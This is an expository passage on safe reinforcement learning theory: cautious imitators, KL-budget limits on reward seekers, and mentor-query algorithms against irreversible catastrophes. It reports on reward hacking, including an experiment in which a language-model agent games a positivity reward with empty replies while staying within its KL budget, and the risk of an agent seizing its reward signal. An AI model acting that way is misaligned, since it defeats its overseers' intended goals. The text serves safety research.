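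Applying the idea to neural networks is harder because training usually produces one network rather than a ranked list of models. An agent could look for disagreement among several networks trained in the same way, but Hubinger and Vlad Mikulik warned that they might all make the same mistake at once. Cohen claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Kosoy added that the method does not protect against a model that does harm through the physical side effects of its computation rather than through its predictions.

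In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments against this claim, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

### Seeking reward while staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models often use imitation to limit what a reward-seeking agent can do. They first train a network to predict text written by people. They then use reinforcement learning to increase some reward, while penalizing the agent for moving too far from the original network, called the base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail when the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator.

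The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy π from the base policy β:

KL(π‖β) = sum over actions a of π(a) · ln(π(a) / β(a))

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If the agent always does something that the base policy does one time in 22,026, the divergence is ln 22,026, or 10 nats. If the base policy never does it, the divergence is infinite.

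If the base policy were the mentor's own, the agent could therefore never do anything that the mentor never does. But a Bayesian imitator averages over its models of the mentor, so it gives some probability to actions the mentor would never take, because it cannot rule them out. So an agent can stay close to the imitator and still be infinitely far from the mentor.

The problem is worst in new situations. For each mentor-model, the proof constructs a copy that behaves identically until some unprecedented event E, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. As with the twin worlds, no evidence before E can distinguish the copy from the original. So if the copy's program is Δ bits longer than the original's, the imitator must assign a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to the mentor switching to such a policy after E.

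Once E has happened, the agent can follow the high-reward policy while diverging from the imitator by a total of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ is 40, a limit of 28 nats is enough for the rest of the agent's life, because after the switch the imitator assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing. Δ includes a small constant, a number needed in the search for a good policy, and the lengths of the programs that compute the reward and recognise E, so the switch requires less divergence when the reward and the event are simple.

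A simple unprecedented event makes Ebtekar and Cohen's agent cautious because it expects that the world might change, but here such an event gives the agent more freedom because the imitator expects that the mentor might change. More training data doesn't solve this, because it can only use up the simplest events, and the complexity of the simplest one yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The extra freedom is dangerous if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for a very capable agent.

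### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model released without fine-tuning for conversation. In conversations between a student and a teacher, the model wrote the student's lines and an agent built on the same model wrote the teacher's. A second program rated how positive each of the student's replies was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

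The unmodified model was also the base policy. In early attempts, a fixed penalty per token either failed to restrain the agent or stopped it from learning. The researchers therefore gave the agent a total KL budget for each conversation and designed it so that it could not exceed this budget. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

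With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty lines, after which the base policy itself assigned high probability to more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

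GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and chose the base policy's teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs and over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. Lengthening the conversations without changing the total budget did not weaken the effect. Empty lines remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

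They suspect, but did not measure, that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was further than that from the people the imitator copies. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small KL divergence. However, silence is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't test whether high-reward policies are simple in general.

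### Using the cautious imitator as the limit

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one from the 2021 paper. As long as the true mentor-model is among the models it keeps, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. The agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the mentor, so a policy that keeps the first within budget also keeps the second within budget.

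In the robot's example, the cautious imitator gives the lift a probability of 0.1. A policy of always taking the lift diverges from the imitator by 2.3 nats per step, but would diverge by only 1.6 from a mentor who follows Model 3. If any kept model gives the lift a probability of zero, the divergence from the imitator is infinite. When no action stays within the divergence limit, the agent declines to act and, ideally, asks the mentor.

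The guarantee is strict only for things the mentor never does. With a budget of 20 nats, even if the budget were measured from the mentor's own policy, the agent could do with certainty something the mentor does once in 485 million times. Nobody has tested the proposal, because there is no practical way to compute the cautious imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of networks might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities.

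### What imitation gives up

A pure imitator converges to its mentor's behaviour, including the mistakes. If the mentor picks among safe actions at random, the imitator does too, while Kosoy's agent learns which is best. Kosoy pointed out in the 2021 discussion that her theorems need stronger assumptions about the mentor because they guarantee nearly the best possible performance, whereas an imitator only has to act like the mentor.

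An imitator also has an advantage over the pessimistic and Golden Handcuffs agents, which avoid all sufficiently simple novelties. If every kept model predicts that the mentor would set off the fire alarm in a fire, an imitator can set it off even if nobody has done so before. An imitator doesn't pursue a reward, so it has no badly specified reward to exploit.

An agent that seeks reward within a KL budget can choose the mentor's better actions more often, but it cannot adopt a strategy that the mentor would never use, however good it is. Cohen and colleagues say their proposal offers no route to "A+ performance", and aim instead for an agent that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

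## Asking when a situation resembles nothing seen before

The cautious imitator needs a prior probability for every mentor-model, and the bound on how many questions it asks becomes useless when the true model's prior is small. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues use no priors over worlds or mentors. Their agent measures how far its current situation is from those where the mentor has already answered, and asks for help when the distance is too great. As the planned run gets longer, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

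### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each step t, the agent observes an input x, a list of n numbers describing its situation. If the delivery robot observes the slope of a ramp and the weight of its load, n is 2. The agent then either chooses an action or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y in situation x causes no catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of its payoffs:

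μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The risks at different steps don't have to be independent, because each payoff already assumes that the agent has survived so far.

Even a low average risk adds up over many steps. At 0.1% per step, the robot has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance, it has to keep the risk near 0.001% per step.

Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as

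regret = ln(mentor's chance of survival) − ln(agent's chance of survival)

and require the total to go to zero. If the mentor would survive with a probability of 99% and the agent with 90%, the regret is 0.095. The logarithms make this stricter than subtracting one probability from the other. With a mentor who survives one run in a million, even an agent certain to fail would be only 0.000001 behind on a plain difference, but its regret is infinite. The mentor's own payoffs must stay above some positive number μ₀. Plaut and colleagues argue that in high-stakes work μ₀ should be close to 1, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should use AI for the job.

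Both chances of survival refer to the inputs that the agent actually encounters. If an action is harmless now but makes a later crash inevitable, its payoff must already be low when the agent takes it, or the regret won't include the damage. The payoffs also cover only survival. A later paper by the same group removes this limitation by extending the result to reward in MDPs.

The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes its payoffs, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. Its behaviour therefore doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of harm that meets the assumption described next, so the designers don't have to choose one. However, the agent can't learn from its own near misses, such as when a robot skids and recovers.

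### When one answer carries over to another situation

The agent can rely on an old answer only if the answer is still nearly right in a similar situation. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Let π(x) be the mentor's action in situation x. There must be a number L such that, for any two situations x and x′ and any step t,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

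When the agent is in x, the payoff for doing what the mentor would do in x differs from the payoff for doing what the mentor would do in x′ by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

Their example is a doctor who ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot is at most one percentage point riskier than what the doctor would do. But suppose ignoring any spot over 3 mm adds a 20% risk. The doctor ignores a spot of exactly 3 mm and treats one of 3.01 mm, so L would have to be at least 20. For a spot of 3.0001 mm it would have to be at least 2,000, and no finite L is enough for every size. Plaut and colleagues reply that these spots would not be similar under a better encoding. For instance, the designers could add a second number to the input, 1 for spots over 3 mm and 0 for the rest. Any two spots on opposite sides of the limit would then be at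 least 1 apart, and an L of 0.2 would cover the added risk.

The formula also implies that where the mentor switches from one action to another, both actions must be almost equally safe. For example, the robot approaching a staircase can either drive forward one centimetre or stop. Driving is perfectly safe until the last centimetre, where it is fatal. If the mentor always stops a metre from the edge, local generalization holds with an L of about 0.01 per centimetre, because any position where driving is fatal is at least 99 centimetres from any position where the mentor would drive. If the mentor drives right up to the last safe centimetre, local generalization fails for every L. The danger is the same in both cases, so whether local generalization holds depends partly on how wide a margin the mentor keeps.

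Lipschitz continuity, a more familiar assumption, requires the payoff of every action to change gradually, which rules out the staircase. If the mentor always takes the safest action, Lipschitz continuity with constant L implies local generalization with constant 2L. The mentor's action in x′ is at least as safe there as any other. Moving from x′ to x can make that action worse by at most L times the distance and another action better by at most the same amount, so in x the other action can be better by at most 2L times the distance.

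### How hard the mentor's policy is to learn

The agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The simplest example is the class of thresholds on a line, such as "take the ramp if its slope is below some angle, otherwise take the lift". The agent doesn't know which angle the mentor uses.

The VC dimension of a policy class is the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every combination of answers. It is 1 for thresholds because some threshold gives "ramp" for a 5° slope and another gives "lift", but none gives "lift" for 5° and "ramp" for 10°.

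The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any learner by choosing each new input after seeing the earlier guesses. It is infinite for thresholds. Suppose the mentor's angle is between 0° and 16°. The adversary presents a slope of 8°, waits for the learner's guess, and declares it wrong. That leaves a range of 8°, and the adversary can repeat this forever by presenting the middle of whatever range remains. If only 1,023 different slopes existed, the adversary could force only ten mistakes.

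Smooth inputs prevent the adversary from reliably placing each new input in an ever-smaller region. The adversary may choose only a probability distribution for the next input, and no region may be more than 1/σ times as probable as under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, the next slope has at most a 1% chance of falling in any given thousandth of the range.

The theorem requires the mentor's policy to come from a class with finite Littlestone dimension, which allows any inputs, or from a class with finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth. In ordinary online learning, where mistakes are recoverable, either condition is enough for sublinear regret. The robot can therefore learn the mentor's threshold if the slopes are smooth. Plaut and colleagues also prove that the mentor's policy must be limited in some way, because if policies are completely unrestricted, an agent that rarely asks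 is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

### The algorithm

The agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm, Hedge, with a distance test. Hedge holds a finite list of policies and gives each a weight, starting with equal weights. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. With a small probability p, it asks the mentor whatever the situation. Hedge then reduces the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
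2. If it didn't ask, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights. This policy proposes an action.
3. It looks up the mentor's stored answers and finds the nearest situation where the mentor took the proposed action. If the distance is above a fixed limit, it asks the mentor and stores the situation with the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Suppose the distance limit is 1° and the mentor takes ramps up to 8°. The stored answers are "ramp" at 3°, 5° and 7.5°, and "lift" at 12°.

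| New slope | Proposal | Nearest stored slope with that answer | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4° | ramp | 5°, 0.4° away | takes the ramp |
| 10° | lift | 12°, 2° away | asks |
| 11.8° | ramp | 7.5°, 4.3° away | asks |
| 8.2° | ramp | 7.5°, 0.7° away | takes the ramp |

At 11.8° the proposal is wrong, and the test rejects it. The stored answer at 12° is very close, but it was "lift", so it is no evidence that the ramp is safe. At 8.2° the proposal is also wrong, because the mentor would have taken the lift, but the test accepts it. By local generalization, this mistake adds a risk of at most 0.7 times L.

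The proof requires the questions in step 1 to be random. Their timing doesn't depend on the situation, so they give Hedge a fair sample of all time steps, whereas the questions in step 3 would give it mostly unusual ones.

Hedge can only handle a finite list, and there are infinitely many possible thresholds, so it is given a list of evenly spaced ones. If the spacing is 1% of the range, the mentor's threshold and the nearest one on the list give different answers on at most 0.5% of the range. For smooth inputs with a σ of 0.1, the two differ on at most 5% of steps. Plaut and colleagues use much finer lists for long runs.

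### Many cheap mistakes

The safety proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the cost of each.

A 2024 analysis by Matteo Russo and colleagues shows that a version of Hedge that asks questions at random makes, on average, at most ln N / p² more mistakes than the best of its N policies, however long it runs. With 100 policies and a p of 0.1, the limit is 461 extra mistakes. Having a million times as many policies would raise that limit by about 1,400. Unlike the cautious imitator, Hedge can follow the majority of the weight and occasionally be wrong, because the distance test keeps any single error from being very harmful.

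The distance test lets the agent act alone only if the mentor has already taken the same action in a situation within the distance limit. The agent's action is therefore worse than the mentor's choice by at most L times that limit.

Plaut and colleagues set the limit at T^(−2/(2n+1)), where n is again the number of dimensions of the input. Leaving out other factors, the number of mistakes then grows as T^(1/(2n+1)), and their total cost is

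T^(1/(2n+1)) · T^(−2/(2n+1)) = T^(−1/(2n+1))

In one dimension, the agent makes about T^(1/3) mistakes over a run of length T, each causing a loss of T^(−2/3), for a total loss of T^(−1/3). A longer run has more mistakes, but the loss from each one shrinks quickly enough that the total still falls.

The agent doesn't need to know L to do this. It only needs to measure distances to stored situations and compare them with the distance limit, which depends only on T and n. The limit shrinks towards zero as T grows, so L times the limit eventually becomes as small as anyone could want. But designers who don't know L can't tell how large T must be for that to happen. The guaranteed bound on the risk is proportional to L, so if they underestimate L by a factor of 1,000, the bound is 1,000 times higher than they think.

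### The bounds

With every main factor included, the guarantees for two actions are

regret ≤ C₁ · (dL / (σμ₀)) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · ln T

questions ≤ C₂ · T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · ln T + Dⁿ)

Here d is the VC or Littlestone dimension, and D is the greatest distance between any two inputs in the run. The bounds are on expected values, and Dⁿ stands for its expected value. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, σ can be left out. C₁ and C₂ don't depend on T, but the proof's limit on C₂ grows roughly as 2.1ⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. For more than two actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action to predict whether the mentor would take that action. This multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

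The agent's questions fall into three groups. The random ones number pT, which comes to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and dominates the bound for long runs. The second group is questions prompted by the distance test when the proposal was wrong, and these are limited by the number of mistakes Hedge can make. The third group is questions prompted by the distance test when the proposal was right. In these cases the agent had no stored situation nearby with the same answer, so these situations must all be further apart than the distance limit. Only so many can fit into the space, which is where Dⁿ comes from. If the distance limit is a tenth of the range, about ten fit along a line, about a hundred in a square and about a thousand in a cube.

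In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues replace Hedge with any suitable algorithm that learns from occasional answers. Regret then falls a little more slowly, as T^(−1/(2n+2)) up to logarithms, but the number of questions grows only as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). In one dimension, the exponent for questions is 3/4, compared with 5/6 for Hedge.

When the mentor is at least as safe as the agent, regret is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it cannot fall during a run. It goes to zero only as the planned length T increases, because an agent planning for a longer run is more careful from the first step. Like Kosoy's agent, this one has to know in advance how long a future it is planning for.

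Both papers mention the "doubling trick" as a way around this, in which the agent plans for a short run, then starts again with a plan twice as long, and so on. This keeps the rate of asking low but weakens the safety guarantee. The short early stages carry the most risk, and being cautious later does not reduce that risk. The bounds for all the stages add up to a finite total. Designers can reduce this total by making the first stage long, but it does not go to zero as the agent keeps running.

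### Thresholds without smooth inputs

An adversary who can choose exact slopes can force endless mistakes about a threshold, but the mistakes don't have to be dangerous. Plaut and colleagues show this with a second algorithm for inputs on a line. It divides the line into short intervals and asks the mentor once in each interval it visits, then repeats that answer there. It can be wrong only in an interval where the mentor's answer changes, and the loss from a mistake there is at most L times the interval's length.

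The adversary could still send every input to that interval. If the agent never asked there again, the many small risks would add up to an almost certain catastrophe. The algorithm therefore splits an interval in half after using it a certain number of times, and asks again in each half. Further mistakes then do at most half as much harm. If the initial intervals have length T^(−3/4), the regret falls as T^(−1/2) and the number of questions grows as T^(3/4).

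This works for any policy that changes its answer a limited number of times along the line. Thresholds are impossible to learn in the standard online model without smooth inputs, so learning to avoid catastrophe is easier here than learning to predict correctly. This is because local generalization makes errors near the threshold almost harmless. Whether the same is true of every class with finite VC dimension remains open.

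### Why the agent cannot simply make no mistakes

Without local generalization, any single mistake could be fatal, so the agent would have to make none, and Hedge guarantees only that it makes few. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent cannot avoid all mistakes with a sublinear number of questions, even for smooth inputs and a very simple class of policies.

In their construction, the input is a random point on a line divided into equal sections. The mentor takes one action in a single secret section and the other action everywhere else. Choosing differently from the mentor is always catastrophic. Suppose there are a million steps, 100,000 sections and 10,000 questions. Each question reveals only whether the section asked about is the secret one, so the agent has at most a 10% chance of finding it. The secret section receives about ten inputs on average, so the agent will almost certainly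 have to act there. If it always takes the common action in sections it hasn't asked about, it causes a catastrophe the first time an input lands in the secret one. If it tries the rare action in one of those sections, it has almost certainly picked the wrong one, which is also catastrophic. Its chance of catastrophe is at least about 90%, and for longer runs with a sublinear number of questions it approaches 100%.

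Local generalization rules out this case because two points on opposite sides of the secret section's edge can be arbitrarily close, yet copying the answer from one to the other is fatal.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

Knowing a class that contains the mentor's policy is a form of realizability, but it concerns the mentor rather than the world. A false assumption also does less harm to this agent than to Kosoy's. Suppose the mentor takes ramps up to 8° when they are dry and up to 3° when they are wet, but the robot's list contains only thresholds that ignore the weather. Hedge will keep proposing wet ramps of 6°. If the input includes wetness and the distance measure gives it enough weight, the robot finds no similar stored case in which the mentor took the ramp, so it asks each time. Near the mentor's true limits, the robot will make some mistakes, but each still adds at most L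 times the distance limit to the risk, because that part of the proof doesn't use the list. The robot loses the guarantee that its questions become rare and its total risk goes to zero. If a fixed share of Hedge's proposals are wrong, the number of questions and the total risk can both keep growing.

The list of policies may also be far too long. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian methods partly because they are hard to compute, but their algorithm has to update every policy on the list. For a VC dimension of 10 and an accuracy of 0.001, the proof allows for about 10⁴⁶ policies. They hope to adapt faster methods from ordinary online learning.

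The mentor's policy must also be fixed, meaning that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input. The payoffs may change over time, but the mentor can't respond to a change that the input doesn't show. If a ramp develops a crack that the input doesn't record, the robot keeps using the old answer. The robot's regret may still be low, but only because the theorem compares the robot with a mentor who would also drive onto the cracked ramp, whereas a real mentor would notice the crack and change their answer.

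The most important assumption is that greater distance from familiar situations means greater danger. Plaut and colleagues point out that people transfer knowledge between similar situations all the time, and that the agent only has to detect unfamiliar situations, which should be easier than building a full encoding of what matters. Detection does require less information, but it only works if the distances are right. A camera image of a wet ramp may differ from one of a dry ramp in only a few reflections. If the robot compares images pixel by pixel, it will treat the wet ramp as familiar and drive on. To avoid this, its distance measure must treat a small change in reflections as important before the mentor has shown that it is. The distance measure must therefore contain some of the knowledge that other designs put in a prior.

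Existing methods for detecting unusual inputs (out-of-distribution detection) could supply the distance measure, but Plaut and colleagues consider it an open question whether the distances these methods use satisfy local generalization. Adding features to the input, such as wetness, temperature and the state of the tyres, makes a dangerous situation less likely to look like a safe one. But every feature adds a dimension, and with ten dimensions the regret falls only as T^(−1/21), while the number of questions grows as T^(41/42), almost as fast as the number of steps, T.

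## Earning high reward where actions cannot be undone

An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still earn no reward. Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction and has three actions. If it takes the corridor, it delivers a parcel and returns to the junction, for a reward of 1. If it takes the stairs, it also delivers a parcel for a reward of 1, but then it falls and stays at the foot of the stairs, earning 0 at every later step. If it waits, it earns 0 and stays at the junction. The mentor always takes the corridor, so it earns 1,000 in 1,000 steps. A robot that always waits never falls, but it earns 0 over the same 1,000 steps.

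A robot that takes the stairs at the first step earns 1 in total. It makes only one mistake, which doesn't reduce its reward at the time. Much of the theory of online learning would not capture this loss, because the robot would be compared with a mentor who is also lying at the foot of the stairs. In an MDP, an agent's actions determine which states it reaches later, so a fair comparison requires a separate run for the mentor from the same starting point.

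*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) measures regret in this way. Plaut and colleagues prove that their agent's total reward comes close to the mentor's in multichain MDPs with infinitely many states, while the agent's questions become rare. The proof chains together three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

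### From constant feedback to occasional questions

In standard online learning, the learner sees a state at each step, predicts the mentor's action, and then finds out what the mentor would have done. An agent that asks for help finds this out only when it asks.

The first reduction takes any learner for the usual game and gives it fewer answers. At each of the T steps, the agent asks with probability k/T, so it asks k questions on average. The learner receives only the steps on which the agent asked. If it makes at most R(k) mistakes on average in the usual game of k steps, it makes at most (T/k) · R(k) on average in the full run.

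The agent again asks at random, so the steps on which it asks are a fair sample of all the steps. If it asks on 10,000 of a million steps and the learner predicts wrongly on five of those 10,000, the learner probably makes about 500 mistakes in the whole run. When the agent asks on k of T steps, the estimated total is T/k times the number of mistakes in the sample. This factor is 100 here, and it grows as the agent asks less.

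In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues relied on an analysis of one algorithm, Hedge. The reduction accepts any learner with a suitable bound, and it can give tighter bounds than that analysis. By a standard bound, a learner with full feedback and a list of 100 policies that includes the mentor's makes at most 7.3 mistakes on average. An agent that asks at one step in ten therefore makes at most 73 mistakes, whereas the Hedge analysis allowed 461.

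### From few mistakes to little harm

Because even one of those mistakes could be fatal, the second reduction adds the earlier paper's distance test, with a limit of ε. Under this test, the robot at the junction never takes the stairs, because it has no stored case of the mentor taking them.

As before, each remaining mistake does at most Lε of harm, so M mistakes do at most LεM in total. The test adds at most M questions where the proposal was wrong and about (D/ε)ⁿ questions per action where it was right. Here n is the number of dimensions and D is the greatest distance between any two states in the run.

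The distance test can make the agent take the corridor on the mentor's advice when the learner proposed the stairs, so the next state is not one that the learner's choice would have led to. The learner's guarantee still applies because it holds against an adversary who picks each state after seeing everything that has happened so far. The proof treats the environment and the distance test together as one such adversary.

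The reduction also adds a second measure of harm, which sums the differences between the mentor's payoffs and the agent's instead of comparing the logarithms of their chances of survival. With this measure, the mentor's payoffs no longer have to stay above a positive number μ₀.

Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). In one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that runs for 100 million steps asks a million random questions and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 · L to the risk, so the total is at most 0.01 · L. The distance test prompts roughly 10,000 more questions.

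These numbers depend on a learner that makes very few mistakes. Many textbook bounds allow about √T mistakes, which would be too many in two or more dimensions. To keep the total harm small, ε would have to shrink faster than 1/√T. The space would then have room for more than T separate situations, so the agent might ask for help at every step. If the mentor's policy is in the learner's class, an assumption called realizability, the number of mistakes with full feedback grows only as the logarithm of T, or not at all if the class has finite Littlestone dimension.

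### From little harm to high reward

The third reduction keeps the algorithm the same and shows that if an agent's total harm is at most R under every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, its regret in an MDP is at most (T + 1) · R.

Let sₜ be the agent's state at step t and aₜ its action. Let mₜ be the mentor's state at the same step of the mentor's own run, and π(s) the mentor's action in state s. The regret is then

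regret = E[ sum of r(mₜ, π(mₜ)) ] − E[ sum of r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where r is the reward. The proof adds and subtracts the reward that the mentor's action would bring in the agent's state, r(sₜ, π(sₜ)). This splits the regret into two parts:

state-based regret = E[ sum of r(mₜ, π(mₜ)) − r(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ]

action-based regret = E[ sum of r(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

State-based regret is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor. Action-based regret is the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states. Here are both for three robots at the junction, over 1,000 steps:

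| What the robot does | Action-based | State-based | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Waits ten times, otherwise takes the corridor | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Takes the stairs at the first step | 0 | 999 | 999 |

The robot on the stairs has no action-based regret, because choosing the stairs earns the same reward on the first move as choosing the corridor, and at the foot of the stairs the mentor would earn no reward either.

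Plaut and colleagues bound both parts by choosing definitions of catastrophe that have little to do with actual disaster. They can do this because the guarantee holds for all such definitions at once.

The action-based part uses the reward itself as the payoff. "Avoiding catastrophe" then means earning what the mentor would earn in the same state, so the action-based regret is at most R.

The state-based part uses a set of states for each step, and a catastrophe occurs if the next state is outside that set. For example, if the set contains only the junction, the catastrophe is a fall. At each step, the agent's action may be less likely than the mentor's to lead into the set. The guarantee is that these differences in probability add up to at most R over the run, whichever sets are chosen.

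The agent and the mentor start in the same state, or at least with the same probabilities for each possible starting state. After that, only differences between their actions can make their chances of being in a given set of states diverge, so at every step the two chances differ by at most R. Since no reward exceeds 1, being in different states from the mentor can reduce the agent's expected reward by at most R per step, or T · R over the run.

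This intermediate result also guarantees safety. If the mentor would never be at the foot of the stairs and R is 0.01, the agent has at most a 1% chance of lying there at the end of the run, and so at most a 1% chance of ever falling.

The factor T appears because an agent can lose reward on every step after an irreversible mistake. Suppose the stairs cause a fall one time in 1,000, and the robot takes them ten times at the beginning of its run. Its chance of falling is about 1%, so it loses about 10 units of reward on average over 1,000 steps, but about 10,000 over a million. The regret in the MDP is therefore sublinear in T only if the total risk tends to zero as T grows.

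Plaut and colleagues believe that this way of splitting regret is new. Other methods usually measure the long-term value of each state or action, which is hard to estimate when a single step can determine the whole outcome. The two parts of their split contain only immediate rewards, and an action's long-term effects appear through the states that follow it.

A second version of the reduction allows the reward to change abruptly between similar states, for instance when the robot earns 1 only if it puts the parcel within a millimetre of a mark. Each mistaken action loses at most 1 in immediate reward, so the action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes. That number grows as T^(1/(2n+2)), up to a logarithm, so the state-based part still dominates the bound.

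### The theorem

The main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The states are points in n-dimensional space, and the agent fully observes its current state.
- There are two actions (or more, with one copy of the learner for each), and the rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows.
- Either this class has VC dimension d and the states are smooth with parameter σ, or it has Littlestone dimension d.
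- The transitions satisfy local generalization. If the agent in state s does what the mentor would do in s′, the probability that the next state lies in any given set changes by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

The expected regret and the expected number of questions in T steps then satisfy

regret ≤ C₁ · L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d ln T + 1/σ)

questions ≤ C₂ · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

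where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on T, and Dⁿ again stands for its expected value. With finite Littlestone dimension, the terms 1/σ disappear. Both bounds are sublinear, so the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

In one dimension the exponent is 3/4. If C₁, L and d are 1 and σ is 0.1, the bound on average regret per step is about 0.28 for a run of 100 million steps and falls below 0.1 at about ten billion steps.

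Smoothness is a strong condition in an MDP because it restricts the environment's transitions. If smoothness is measured against the uniform distribution, no action can lead to one exact position with certainty. Plaut and colleagues also allow any other fixed distribution, so the designers could give extra weight to a few states, such as the junction, but at most 1/σ states can be certain outcomes. An environment with exact, predictable movements therefore generally needs the Littlestone version of the theorem, which does not cover even simple thresholds on a line.

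### What is new in the guarantee

Kosoy's theorem also covers traps without resets, but only in MDPs with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses. The new theorem allows infinitely many states, and the agent may never see the same one twice. The other earlier approach to multichain MDPs, by Maillard and colleagues, uses simulated roll-outs, so it needs a simulator instead of a mentor.

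The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent can work in environments that never repeat, but they need a Bayesian posterior over an enormous list of worlds. The new agent has no world-model, and its regret bound contains no prior probability. It keeps weights on possible mentor policies, which somewhat resemble a posterior, but the number of policies affects the bound only through its logarithm. In Kosoy's bound, the number of hypotheses appears to the sixth power.

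The new standard of performance is stricter than some earlier ones and weaker than others. Ebtekar and Cohen also compare their agent with its mentors, and their rate does not get worse as the number of dimensions grows. But they start the comparison from the agent's current position, so a robot at the foot of the stairs may have no shortfall. The new theorem compares the robot with a mentor who is still delivering parcels, so the robot's regret grows at every step.

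Kosoy compares her agent with the best possible policy, whereas the new agent only has to match the mentor. It never uses its rewards, so it cannot deliberately do better. If the mentor always takes a slow corridor that gives a reward of 0.5, the agent will learn to take it too, even if a fast corridor that gives 1 is just as safe. But because the agent ignores rewards, the guarantee holds for every reward function at once. Nobody has to specify the robot's goals, provided the mentor's behaviour already reflects them.

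Plaut and colleagues suggest that theirs may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous environment without resets. "High reward" means high by the mentor's standard. Kosoy had already proved something similar for finite MDPs, so the claim to be first depends on the environment being unbounded.

### Slow rates and unused data

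The bound becomes very weak as the number of dimensions, n, grows. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret falls only as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps in one dimension but 10²² in ten, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions.

The main cause is that the agent learns only from its own questions and starts with no answers, so it has to ask enough questions to cover the space. A delivery firm might have records of a million trips by human couriers, but the algorithm would not use them. Plaut and colleagues expect that such data could greatly improve the bounds, though they have not proved a theorem for this case. The intermediate result about states supports their expectation, because an agent whose states are distributed almost like the mentor's should mostly meet situations that resemble the mentor's past trips.

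The agent still has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy. If the class doesn't contain it, the total risk might not go to zero, and the third reduction, which multiplies that risk by T, then gives no useful guarantee. The computation is also no easier than before. For a VC dimension of 10 and a million steps, the list in the paper's concrete algorithm can contain about 10⁷⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

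The paper suggests the doubling trick for an agent that doesn't know T. This works for the first reduction, where mistakes are recoverable, but it undermines the third, because an agent that falls into a trap in the first stage loses reward in every later stage. If the risk of falling into one in that stage is 1%, the expected loss can approach 1% of T, which is linear in T.

### Doing without the mentor

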